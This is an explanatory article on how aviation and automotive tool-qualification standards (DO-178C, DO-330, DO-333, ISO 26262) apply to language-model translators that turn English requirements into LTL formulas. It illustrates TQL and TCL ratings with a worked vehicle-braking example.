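# Software tool qualification standards and language-model specification translators

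## Specification translators and the idea of a qualified tool

Engineers use software tools to write software for aircraft and cars. Compilers turn source code into machine code, code generators produce source code from diagrams, and verification tools search programs for errors. A fault in one of these tools can put an error into the product or hide an existing one. Safety standards therefore set rules for tool qualification, the process of showing that engineers can rely on a tool, for a stated use in a stated project, without verifying its output. In civil aviation, these rules are in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, and its companion DO-330, which covers tools. For road vehicles, they are in ISO 26262.

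A specification translator is a tool that turns a requirement in ordinary language into a formula that a verifier can process. Researchers now build such translators from large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A language model usually picks its output partly at random, and nobody can tell from its internal workings why it produced one formula rather than another. The committees behind DO-178C and DO-330 finished those standards in December 2011 with conventional programs in mind, so it is unclear how their rules apply to these translators, or whether a translator's output could ever be used unchecked.

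### From an English sentence to a safety claim

Most requirements are first written in English, which is ambiguous. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has some property, so the property must first be written in mathematical notation. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) cites a finding that this often increases development time by about 30%. The work is mostly done by specialists, who still translate industrial requirements by hand, according to *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025). Many organisations lack the resources to do this for a whole requirements document, so they skip formal analysis or limit it to a few requirements (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*).

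Older translators handle ambiguity by restricting the input. A tool called FRET accepts only requirements written in FRETish, a restricted form of English that engineers have to learn first. A language model accepts the requirement as written. Newcomb and Ochoa gave each of six models two worked examples and a requirement, and instructed it to return a formula with a short explanation of which phrase became which part of the formula. They ran each of 15 requirements five times on every model. This kind of translator consists of a general-purpose model and a prompt, and an engineering team could assemble one in an afternoon.

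The formula then goes to another tool. A model checker, such as NuSMV, checks the formula against every sequence of states that a model of the system can produce. It either confirms that the formula is true of all of them or returns a counterexample, a sequence that makes the formula false. A program synthesiser constructs a program that satisfies the formula. A runtime monitor runs alongside the finished system and raises a warning when the observed behaviour violates the formula.

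Whichever tool the engineers choose, they want to end with a safety claim in English, for example that the vehicle brakes for obstacles. The tool works only on a formula, so the English claim follows from its result only if the formula allows exactly the behaviour that the people who wrote the requirement meant to allow. Such a formula is a faithful translation.

### One requirement and three formulas

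The formal language in most of this work is linear temporal logic, or LTL. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, an endless sequence of system states at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step some basic statements, such as "the alarm is on", are true and the others are false. Four operators connect the steps:

- G p ("globally"): p is true now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later step.
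- p U q ("until"): q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.
- p W q ("weak until"): either p U q is true, or p is true now and at every later step, whether or not q ever comes.

LTL also uses the implication of ordinary logic, p → q, which is false only when p is true and q is false. An implication is therefore true whenever its left-hand side is false. A formula is true of a trace when it is true at step 0, and a system satisfies a formula when the formula is true of every trace the system can produce.

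Take the requirement "When the obstacle alarm is raised, the vehicle shall brake until the obstacle is cleared." It needs three basic statements: *alarm* (the alarm is on), *brake* (the vehicle is braking) and *clear* (the obstacle has gone). A faithful translation is

G(alarm → (brake W clear)).

At every step, if the alarm is on, the vehicle brakes from that step onwards and may stop braking only when the obstacle has gone. If the obstacle never goes, the vehicle never stops braking, as it should when, for example, a lorry is parked in front of it.

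Now suppose that the translator drops the G and returns alarm → (brake W clear). It still looks much like the English sentence, and a reader in a hurry might prefer it for being shorter. Here is a trace on which the two formulas come apart:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | off | off | off | on | on |
| brake | off | off | off | off | off |
| clear | no | no | no | no | no |

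An obstacle appears at step 3 and the vehicle drives into it. Without the G, the formula applies only to step 0. The alarm is off at that step, so the left-hand side of the implication is false and the formula is true, whatever happens later. With the G, the implication has to be true at every step. It is true at steps 0, 1 and 2 because the alarm is off. At step 3 the alarm is on, so brake W clear has to be true, but it is false because the vehicle is not braking and the obstacle has not gone. The G formula is therefore false, and the trace counts as a violation.

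The formula without the G is a weak formula, meaning that it allows behaviour which the requirement forbids.

A translator can also err in the other direction. Newcomb and Ochoa list F, G and U as the temporal operators of their study, without the weak until, and U is in any case the obvious match for the English word "until". It gives

G(alarm → (brake U clear)).

The formula p U q is equivalent to p W q together with F q, so it requires the obstacle to go away eventually. Suppose a parked lorry never moves, the alarm comes on at step 3, and the vehicle brakes from step 3 onwards without ever releasing the brakes. The controller has behaved correctly, but the formula is false. The table compares both errors with the faithful formula. In its "ordinary stop", the alarm is on and the vehicle brakes at steps 3 to 5, and the obstacle is gone from step 6.

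| Formula | Ordinary stop | Missed braking | Parked lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(alarm → (brake W clear)) | true | false | true |
| alarm → (brake W clear) | true | true | true |
| G(alarm → (brake U clear)) | true | false | false |

All three formulas agree on the ordinary stop, so an engineer who tests only that scenario will find nothing wrong, whichever formula the translator produced.

### Which error the engineers notice

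Although the two mistakes look equally small on paper, they have very different effects in a project, which explains much of the caution that translators require.

With the strong until, a model checker returns the parked-lorry trace as a counterexample. An engineer who reads it sees a vehicle standing in front of an obstacle with its brakes on, recognises this as correct, and looks for the mistake in the formula. If every obstacle in the engineers' model of the road eventually clears, the formula passes and the mistake stays in the file. The pass is still good evidence for the claim, because any system that satisfies the strong-until formula also satisfies the faithful one.

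When the G is missing, the faithful formula instead implies the weak one, so a pass proves less than the engineers think. If the alarm is always off when the vehicle starts, as one would expect, the weak formula is true of every trace of every controller, including one with no connection to the brakes, and a pass proves nothing. The model checker produces traces only for failures, so the pass comes without one. Since a pass is also the result everyone hoped for, nobody has a reason to open the file again.

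The two formulas also give different results in a synthesiser. It cannot produce a program for the strong-until formula, because no program inside the vehicle can guarantee that somebody moves the lorry. It can produce one for the weak formula, but it may return a program that reads the alarm only once, at start-up.

Runtime monitors are a partial exception. A monitor with the strong-until formula never reports a violation for the parked lorry, because the lorry might still move. The mistake goes unnoticed, but the monitor raises exactly the same warnings as it would with the faithful formula. A monitor with the weak formula reaches its verdict at step 0 and raises no warnings for the rest of the drive.

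A better verifier would not catch the error in the braking example, because the checker starts from the formula and the error is already in it. DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, requires evidence that a verification method is sound. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* (2015), the summary of a seminar of researchers and industrial engineers, explains soundness as never asserting that something is true when it is false. A perfectly sound checker could still have produced every pass in the example. Translation errors are not rare, and Beg and colleagues mention an existing tool, Req2Spec, that correctly formalised 71% of 222 automotive requirements at Bosch.

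### Grading software by the harm it could do

A weak formula matters more if the software runs the flight controls than if it runs a reading light, so safety standards grade software by the harm it could cause. A 2018 report from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, quotes the stated purpose of DO-178C, which is to produce software that "performs its intended function with a level of confidence in safety" in line with the airworthiness rules. Greater possible harm calls for more confidence, and therefore more evidence.

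DO-178C has five software levels. *DesCert* (2022), a paper on designing software with certification in view, lists them with the worst effect of a failure at each: catastrophic at Level A, hazardous at B, major at C, minor at D, and no effect at E. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the European regulator, EASA, accepts DO-178C as one way of complying with its rules. Under that document, the system safety process, not the software team, sets the level based on the severity of the failures that the function could cause. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, must then satisfy every objective that DO-178C attaches to the level. Some objectives apply only at Level A, such as verifying machine code that a compiler has added and that corresponds to nothing in the source code. The software level also helps determine how strictly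 engineers must qualify a tool.

ISO 26262 has a comparable scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest). Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver or someone else could still avoid the harm. The three ratings together determine which ASIL applies, or whether ordinary quality management is enough. The aviation levels, as *DesCert* lists them, have no direct counterpart to the third rating. In the braking example, missed braking may rate lower in a car with an attentive driver than in a car without one, because the driver can still reach the pedal.

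### Certification credit, and why it stays with one project

The applicant presents evidence for each objective, and the authority decides whether to accept it. Airworthiness Certification Services, a consultancy, defines certification credit as the authority's acceptance that a process, product or demonstration satisfies a certification requirement. A team that offers a model checker's pass as evidence that its software meets a requirement is seeking credit for the pass. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, applicants have been able to seek such credit since DO-333 appeared without first justifying formal methods as an alternative to the usual methods. The same page states that engineers generally have to qualify the tools they use to create such evidence.

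DO-178C defines tool qualification as whatever an applicant must do before the authority will grant credit for a tool's work, and it ties that credit to "a specific airborne system". A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. DO-178C sorts such tools by three criteria, according to the errors they could introduce or miss, and ISO 26262 has its own ratings for the same purpose. *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards*, a set of slides, quotes DO-178C's description of verification as typically a combination of reviews, analyses and tests. A competent person's reading of each formula against its requirement could therefore count as verification, if the review is good enough.

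A specification translator cannot be bought already qualified. Under both DO-330 and ISO 26262, the tool's user is fully responsible for qualification, and the result holds only for a specific application, according to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021). A supplier can provide a qualification kit, which may contain requirements, test reports and a description of the conditions under which the tool works, but the user still has to show that the project falls within those conditions.

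The Dagstuhl summary points out that a verification method may be sound on one type of problem and unsound on another, so evidence from one use does not carry over to the next. For tools that qualified under the older DO-178B, EASA also expects an impact analysis whenever the tool or its operating environment changes. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software model checker still in active development, describes the conflict between frequent releases and qualification as acute, since each release with new capabilities may need qualifying again. A translator that depends on a commercial language model would have the same problem, and its developers would not control when the model changes.

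IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, uses "qualification" differently, to mean a level of quality that a tool has before anyone uses it. Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from a user group of the bodies that publish DO-178C, warns against confusing the two meanings. The group's papers explain DO-178C and have no official force.

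### Why the compiler needs no qualification

The compiler is the clearest case of a tool that engineers trust with critical software but do not qualify. It could introduce errors, since it generates every instruction that runs on the aircraft. But the team tests the compiled program, which should reveal any compilation fault that affects the program's behaviour. Some people in the drone industry had feared that regulators would force them to buy expensive certified compilers. Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1052 Complier Clarifications* (2019) states that DO-178C does not require this, and that many applicants have used the free compiler GCC successfully on Level A projects.

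The compiler becomes acceptable, for that product only, once the team has satisfied all the verification objectives for the program. This does not make it a qualified tool. Engineers trust a compiler's output because they have checked it, so a new version, or even a change of compiler options, can invalidate the team's earlier tests and coverage analyses.

Like an unqualified compiler, a specification translator is upstream of a great deal of verification, but formal verification is not independent of the translator. Engineers write tests from the requirements without the compiler's help, whereas the verifier checks the program against the translator's formula. A test engineer who reads the English sentence, sets off the alarm a few seconds into a drive and watches for braking would catch the controller that the weak formula let through, so the missing G does limited damage if the project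 keeps that test. But teams adopt formal verification partly to drop such tests, and without this one, no later step compares the vehicle with the English sentence.

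## Deciding whether a translator needs qualification under DO-178C

Under section 12.2 of DO-178C, an assessor first decides whether a tool needs qualification and then how strict the qualification must be. EASA accepts this section, together with DO-330, as a method of tool qualification. The applicant proposes a classification for each tool while planning the project, and the authority may dispute it.

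Neither step depends on how the tool works internally. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, trace this to the terms of reference of the committee that wrote DO-178C, which called for objectives of a "technology independent nature". An assessor therefore asks the same questions about a language model as about a 1990s code generator, and the answers depend on how the engineers use the formula.

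### Whether anyone verifies the formula

DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified if it takes over or reduces a required process and nobody verifies its output. A translator usually meets the first condition, because it drafts formulas in an engineer's place, and those formulas normally end up in a requirements document or a formal analysis, both of which the standard covers.

A translator needs no qualification if no objective depends on the formulas it produces. For example, engineers might run draft requirements through a translator to find contradictions, rewrite the English, and throw the formulas away. The translator may have missed several contradictions, but the team still has to do all the required reviews of the final text. FTP1055, from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, states without exception that a tool needs no qualification if it does not help to establish compliance with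 an objective.

The Forum applies the second half of the condition, verified output, differently to tools that can introduce an error and tools that can only miss one. If a tool can introduce an error, verifying its output independently of the tool is enough. For a tool that can only miss an error, the verification must also confirm the activity that the tool took over. A model checker's output, for example, is the word "true", which nobody can verify by reading it, so the only real check is to establish the result again in some other way. A translator's formula can be compared with the English sentence it came from. It is therefore easier to avoid qualifying a translator than to avoid qualifying the model checker that uses its formulas.

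Verifying a formula "independently of the tool" means not relying on the tool's own explanation of it. Explanations like those that Newcomb and Ochoa's translators returned can guide the reviewer, but they may not match the formula. If the explanation reads "whenever the alarm is raised" and the formula has no G operator, a reviewer who compares only the explanation with the requirement will approve a formula that is too weak.

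Reviewing only a sample of the formulas also does not remove the need for qualification. If a project has 400 requirements and engineers review the formulas for 40 of them, the other 360 formulas are unverified, even if all 40 were correct. The sample provides evidence about the tool, the kind of evidence an applicant collects to qualify it.

### Three criteria and five levels

If the formula does go unverified, the assessor moves on to the kind of damage that the tool could do. Section 12.2 has three criteria:

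- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a verification process and could fail to detect an error, and the team also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing another verification process, or a development process that could affect the airborne software.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool, in its intended use, could fail to detect an error.

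The criterion and the software level together give the tool qualification level, or TQL, which is DO-330's grade of rigour from TQL-1 (strictest) to TQL-5:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Level E is not in the table because DO-178C sets no objectives for it, so there is no credit to seek. By the Forum's count, a TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool 14, and most tools are TQL-5.

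Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives an example for each row. A code generator that turns an architectural description into package or class structures falls under criterion 1. Most verification tools fall under criterion 3, because they perform their own check and the team doesn't use the result to justify dropping anything else. The example for criterion 2 is model-based testing combined with a qualified code generator, where the team tests the model and relies on those tests to reduce verification of the generated code.

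Criterion 2 is the newest of the three. The previous edition, DO-178B, had only two categories, development tools and verification tools. The EASA document that recognises DO-178C has a table that places the old development tools under criterion 1 and the old verification tools under criterion 2 or 3, depending on how the team uses them. If criterion 2 applies at Level A or B, the applicant has to requalify the tool under DO-330, whereas an applicant who needs only TQL-5 can continue with the old process. A passing result that replaces other work therefore needs stronger support than one that adds to existing work. This seems right, since cancelling a check removes a chance to find an error.

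### The same translator in four uses

Suppose that the vehicle in the braking example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, so that DO-178C applies, and that the parked lorry is a fuel truck. The engineers have one translator, with one model and one prompt. Its classification changes with its place in the project:

| Use of the formula, and whether anyone verifies it | Criterion | TQL at Levels A, B, C, D |
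|---|---|---|
| Becomes a requirement from which code is written or synthesised; unverified | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Goes to a checker whose pass replaces other verification; unverified | 2 | 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Automates one check and replaces nothing else; unverified | 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Fully reviewed, or earns no credit | none | none |

Criterion 1 probably applies to a translator when code is synthesised from its formulas. The criterion covers output that "is part of the airborne software", and this wording gives some support to the objection that a formula is only a line in a document. But the Forum's explanation of the criterion lists requirements first among the outputs, followed by architecture, source code, executable object code and parameter data. This reading is unofficial but hard to reject, because if the translator omits the G from the braking formula and a synthesiser works from the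 result, the faulty program is on the aircraft.

Testing removes the need to qualify the compiler but not this translator. Under DO-178C, engineers derive test cases from the software requirements, and here the formula is the software requirement. For example, the formula alarm → (brake W clear) applies only at start-up because it has no "always" operator. A test engineer working from it will switch the alarm on at start-up, see the aircraft brake, and record a pass, even if the aircraft would not brake for a later alarm.

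At Level A, a translator whose output is not verified needs TQL-1. Qualifying it lets the team skip the review in which DO-178C has them check that the high-level requirements, the software requirements developed from the system requirements, comply with those system requirements and are accurate and consistent. At Levels A and B, someone other than the author must do this review. The Forum's example of a TQL-1 tool is a Level A code generator whose generated source code nobody reviews against the diagrams. The equivalent here is a translator whose formulas nobody reviews against the original sentences.

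The team could also try to move the translator out of the software project by having systems engineers run it and hand over the formula as a system requirement. This would not make the formula any safer. Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C places "foundational reliance" on the system requirements, so a weak formula that arrives as one would initially be presumed sound. DO-330 could still be applied to the translator because, as Rapita Systems points out, its guidance also covers tools for systems design.

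Runtime monitors also fall under criterion 1, although engineers tend to think of them as verification. If the monitor runs on the aircraft, the formula inside it is airborne software, and the relevant software level is the monitor's.

If programmers write the braking software from the English sentence and the translator's formula goes only to a model checker, the translator cannot insert an error into that software. But if the formula is missing its G ("always") operator, the checker can pass a controller that never brakes. If the team cancels its braking tests because of that pass, the translator meets criterion 2.

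An assessor would probably treat the translator and the checker as a single verification tool, even if the applicant argued that only the checker needs classifying because it does all the detecting. Otherwise the applicant could qualify the checker, which is more reliable, and leave out the translator, where errors are common.

If the team keeps its tests and claims credit only for the one analysis that the checker performs, the translator falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5 at every software level. A weak formula makes that analysis worthless, but the tests may still find the error. The same classification applies if the team uses the translator only to check a formula that an engineer wrote by hand. The translator produces its own formula from the same sentence, and another program compares the two. If the team accepts agreement between them in place of a human review of the formula,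 and drops nothing else, the translator has automated only that review.

Applicants and authorities are most likely to disagree about whether criterion 2 or criterion 3 applies, because the answer depends on what counts as "another" process. For example, teams usually meet the objective that the code complies with its requirements by testing. An applicant can argue that formal analysis is now the method for this objective, so the tests were never an additional process and criterion 3 applies. The authority can answer that the tests also showed things the analysis does not, such as how the software behaves on the real hardware, so dropping them is the kind of reduction criterion 2 describes. The disagreement matters only at Levels A and B, where criterion 2 leads to TQL-4 and criterion 3 to TQL-5. At Levels C and D, both lead to TQL-5.

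A translator needs no qualification, even at Level A, if an engineer compares every formula it drafts with the corresponding requirement and corrects it where necessary. The translator then saves drafting time but no reviewing time. At Levels A and B, the team also has to consider who counts as each formula's author. An engineer who writes the prompt, picks one of several answers and edits it has in effect written the formula, so on a cautious reading someone else should verify it.

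These classifications can change without anybody deciding to change them. A team may begin by reviewing the translator's drafts carefully, find few mistakes in the first two hundred, and start to read the rest more quickly. The translator is still recorded as needing no qualification, but its output now goes largely unverified. If the formulas have become requirements, it has moved from the bottom row of the table to the top one.

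### A formula written by hand needs a review too

DO-333 adds an objective for requirements that a team translates into formal notation as the basis for a formal analysis. The team must show, by review or analysis, that each formal statement is a conservative representation of the original requirement. The same demonstration is needed whether an experienced engineer or a language model wrote the formal statement.

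When a team uses a translator only to produce input for a checker, DO-333 already requires the review that makes qualifying the translator unnecessary. Replacing the engineer with a language model therefore adds no new step, and the team needs to consider qualification only if it wants to stop doing that review.

"Conservative" is a weaker condition than "faithful". T(f) is the set of traces that make a formula f true, and R is the set of traces that the requirement allows. The formula is faithful when T(f) = R and conservative when T(f) ⊆ R, meaning that the requirement allows every trace that satisfies the formula. If a sound checker passes the system, all the system's traces are in T(f). If the formula is also conservative, those traces are all in R, which is what the engineers want to establish.

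Of the two faulty formulas from the braking example, only the strong-until version is conservative. In this use, DO-333's condition therefore permits that harmless error but rules out the dangerous error of omitting the G.

A conservative translation is no longer enough once the formula becomes a requirement. No braking software can satisfy the strong-until formula, so it is wrong as a software requirement, and reviewers should reject it in the review for accuracy.

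The condition reverses direction when the formula states an assumption about the surroundings. Engineers often tell a checker to consider only those traces on which some assumption is true. If a translator turns "ground crew normally remove obstacles" into G(alarm → F clear), it drops the word "normally", and the checker excludes traces on which a truck stays where it is after an alarm. An assumption is dangerous when it forbids too much. If E is the set of traces that can really occur, a safe assumption a needs E ⊆ T(a). Under DO-333, the applicant describes and justifies the assumptions behind a formal analysis. A reviewer of translated formulas has to know which of them are assumptions before deciding which kind of mistake to look for.

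Formal analysis can supplement this review but cannot by itself replace it. AdaCore, another tool vendor, suggests using formal analysis under DO-333 to supplement or replace reviews. It cites DO-178C's distinction between reviews, which give a qualitative assessment of correctness, and analyses, which give repeatable evidence of it. Formal analysis can check some properties of a set of requirements, such as whether two formulas contradict each other. It cannot by itself compare a formula with an English sentence, because the sentence has no formal meaning until somebody translates it, and the correctness of that translation is what is in doubt. Somebody who understands both the sentence and the formula has to read them.

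The best-known worked examples of DO-333 come from a study that NASA commissioned from Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012 because it expected applicants to need more guidance than the supplement contains. In *DO-333 Certification Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller (2014) applied three formal methods to the same avionics example, a flight guidance system with two channels. Besides model checking, they used theorem proving, in which engineers construct a mathematical proof using software, and abstract interpretation, which computes a safe overestimate of the values a program's variables can take.

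Theorem proving and model checking generally start from a property that someone has written in logic, so the objective on translated requirements applies directly to them. Abstract interpretation typically looks for errors such as division by zero, which are errors in any program regardless of its requirements, so it has little use for a specification translator. Cofer and Miller focus on evidence that could satisfy the verification objectives in section 6 of DO-178C. Their case studies do not cover a complete certification effort, so they show what an applicant could submit but not whether an authority would accept it.

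### What the authorities have published on AI-based tools

Section 12.2 does not mention artificial intelligence, and for some years it was unclear whether authorities would apply it unchanged to AI-based tools. In a discussion paper for the September conference of the Asia-Pacific directors general of civil aviation, EASA (2026) proposes a domain-specific "risk-based filter" for AI-based tools that approved organisations use. Under the proposal, tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

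This is close to section 12.2, and an applicant with a specification translator would reach nearly the same answers under both. However, the word "fully" rules out the sample of 40 formulas from 400. "May not require" is more guarded than the Forum's "no qualification is necessary", and lets an authority ask for more. The filter is also wider, covering any safety-related activity of an approved organisation. That would include maintenance, where there may be no DO-178C objective to claim credit for.

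The paper is a contribution to an international discussion and is not binding. It also leaves open how an applicant would qualify a tool built on a trained model. EASA's Concept Paper on AI approaches that subject from the side of AI systems in operation. It warns that people may over-trust the output of AI systems and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. This should worry teams that plan to rely on reviewed drafts, because an engineer who approves dozens of formulas in an afternoon is in much the same position as a controller who accepts dozens of suggestions from a machine.

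The FAA's advisory circular on DO-178C matches EASA's document as far as practicable, so section 12.2 also applies in the United States. The FAA appears to have published no comparable statement on AI-based development tools. Its main document on AI, *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, explains how the agency intends to assure the safety of AI and to use AI for safety. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the agency wants a new approach because ordinary design assurance assumes that a designer can readily explain every aspect of the design. This is a serious obstacle for a neural network that helps to fly the aircraft, but it matters much less for a translator whose output is reviewed, because the reviewer has to understand the formula but not how the model produced it.

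The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) is an interim policy for the agency's own employees and contractors, with a cancellation date in March 2026. It does not cover applicants. *BWB and AI*, a mid-2026 blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions, reports that FAA staff have no rule or advisory circular for assessing an aircraft design produced with AI. From the agency's policy documents and recent rulemaking, JDA infers that the FAA would treat AI output as final design data that has to meet the existing airworthiness requirements. If this one firm's forecast is right, a formula from a language model would face neither looser nor stricter requirements because of its origin.

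ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from June, lists two forthcoming standards. ED-324, also known as ARP6983, comes from a joint aviation group on artificial intelligence and is due at the end of 2026. ISO 22440, a draft on AI and functional safety in general, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The slides mention no equivalent for ED-324, so for now an applicant who wants to use a translator on an aircraft project has to argue from the 2011 text of DO-178C section 12.2.

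## Rating confidence in a translator under ISO 26262

DO-178C lets a team leave a translator unqualified only if somebody verifies its formulas or no certification credit depends on them. ISO 26262 is more flexible because engineers estimate how likely people are to notice a tool's error at any later stage, and a medium likelihood gets a middle rating. The rules are in clause 11 of Part 8, "Confidence in the use of software tools", and cover any tool that a team uses to develop a safety-related system or its hardware or software.

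The ISO 26262 rules on tool confidence appear to cover language models too. Validas, a Munich firm that qualifies tools for clients, sorts AI used in development into two classes from ISO/TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, and holds that engineers can apply ISO 26262 to both. In class B1, the AI's decisions shape code or tests that enter the product, while in class B2 it only assists engineers. A translator that feeds a synthesiser directly would be in B1, and one that drafts formulas for an engineer is probably in B2. Teams now work with the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, but the third edition may bring more specific rules. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the consultancy Omnex, expects that edition in the second quarter of 2028 and lists the validation of machine learning among the gaps for the committees to close.

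### Describing the use

Before rating a tool, the team has to describe it in a plan. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) lists what the plan has to specify: the tool's identity, configuration, use case and operating environment, the highest ASIL involved, and the qualification methods. Identity and configuration mean a version number and a list of options for a compiler, but for a translator they mean the exact version of the language model, the prompt with its worked examples, the settings that control randomness, and any program that extracts the formula from the model's answer.

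Bagnara warns that changing a single compiler option can lead a code-analysis tool to analyse the wrong code. A translator is just as sensitive to its prompt. If the prompt lists the operator "until" but not "weak until", the translator will probably produce the strong-until error from the braking example. A team that adds the missing operator then has a different tool to describe. LHP, another consultancy, treats the whole AI workflow as the tool. It would keep even a correct artefact out of the safety case, the documented argument that the product is safe, if the artefact came from an undated AI session with no record of the prompt or the model.

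The use case matters as much as the configuration. Guo (2022), in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, gives the example of a simulator. If engineers use it for a quick look at a model that they will later validate fully on the real hardware, a simulator fault has no effect on the product. If simulated runs replace part of that validation, the same fault could leave an error undetected. The team has to rate the two uses separately.

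### Two ratings and a confidence level

Tool impact (TI) is the easier rating. In *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch base it on whether a tool failure can put a safety-related fault into the product or cause the team to miss one. If the team can give an argument that neither can happen, the tool gets TI1. Otherwise, including when nobody knows, it gets TI2.

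A translator nearly always gets TI2. Even when engineers only use it to search draft requirements for contradictions and then discard the formulas, as in the previous section, TI1 is hard to justify. The translator could report a contradiction that does not exist, and an engineer might "repair" a correct sentence. TI2 is the safer rating for this use and adds little work, because the full review of the final text already protects against this error.

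Tool error detection (TD) is the engineers' confidence that some measure will prevent the tool's malfunction or detect its wrong output. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers all other cases. An article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering objects to the common use of "low" for TD3, because TD3 is also the rating for a process that nobody has analysed.

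Together, TI and TD give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification, while TCL2 and TCL3 tools do. The name of the scale causes a lot of confusion. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence, while Bagnara describes it as low. Siemens means that the project as a whole is well protected, and Bagnara means that the tool itself needs little trust. Bagnara's reading is more useful for a translator. According to Validas, a team using a TCL1 tool should not rely on the tool being correct and must verify everything it produces. An advertisement that a tool has "achieved TCL1" is therefore not evidence of the tool's quality.

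ISO 26262 differs from DO-178C in two ways that affect translators. TI does not distinguish between inserting an error and failing to detect one, so a translator that feeds a synthesiser and one that feeds only a model checker both get TI2, although DO-178C puts them under different criteria. The ASIL affects the choice of qualification method but not the TCL, whereas DO-178C determines the TQL from both the criterion and the software level.

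### The same translator in three processes

Suppose that the vehicle in the braking example is a car again, and that one team uses its translator in three different processes:

| What happens after the translator returns a formula | TI | TD | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the formula, and no later step compares the car with the English requirement | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Test engineers write vehicle tests from the English requirement, without seeing the formula | TI2 | TD2, arguably | TCL2 |
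| An independent reviewer compares every formula with its requirement, and the team has shown that such reviews catch errors | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |

Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022), a tool vendor's handbook, gives the same ratings as the top row to a code generator whose source code nobody verifies.

It is less clear whether independent vehicle tests would catch the translator's errors. They would probably expose the missing "always" operator, but they cover only the situations that somebody thought of. For example, the translator might return G(alarm → brake), which requires braking only while the alarm is on. If the alarm flickers off for a moment, the car may release its brakes in front of the obstacle without violating the formula. If the alarm stays on throughout every test, the tests will not reveal this error.

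An assessor could raise a more basic objection. The definition of TD, as given in Iskande's *ISO 26262 Essentials*, covers a malfunction "and its corresponding erroneous output". The translator's output is a formula, but a vehicle test examines the car. If the controller happens to brake correctly, the tests pass and the weak formula stays in the project, where it could later pass a worse version of the controller. On this strict reading, the tests do not detect the translator's error and the rating stays at TD3.

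The case for TD2 rests on the aim of clause 11, which Siemens describes as confidence that the team will catch a tool's failure "before violating a safety requirement". The tests provide some of that confidence. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues accept a similar argument in *ISO 26262*, a paper about applying the standard, for tools that measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. If two stages of testing both aim for full coverage and use different measuring tools, a gap that one tool misses will probably show up with the other, even though neither tool inspects the other's output. They add that the argument holds only if both stages have equally strict goals and the team has checked the side conditions. For the translator, that would mean writing tests for each translated requirement and repeating them on every new version of the software. TD2 seems fair for a team that does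 both, but a team that tests a selection of requirements once should stay at TD3.

An independent review of every formula avoids the objection, because the reviewer looks at the output itself. To support TD1, the team needs to know that its reviewers find errors. The team could remove the G from some correct formulas, mix them into the normal workload and count how many the reviewers correct. People vary a good deal at this task, so the team should test the reviewers who will do the work, under the same time pressure.

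### Why TD1 needs evidence

TD grades the process in which a tool is used rather than the tool itself. Slotosch and colleagues illustrate this with a compiler in a project that tests its product code. If a compiler defect corrupts the product, the tests will very likely reveal it, because the product's outputs will differ from the expected ones. If the same defect corrupts the test program, the tests become unreliable and may miss a fault in the product.

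This also means that a vendor cannot determine the rating for a customer. Semiconductor Engineering says that claiming TD1 for a tool on its own is often unfeasible, but that redundant tools or laborious reviews of the results could justify the claim. Some vendors sell a complete chain of their own tools, in which one tool checks another, and claim TCL1 for the chain. Siemens warns that even a slight difference between the certified chain and the customer's own voids the certification. A vendor that sells a translator with a model checker could make the same claim, but with less justification, because the checker takes the translator's formula as given.

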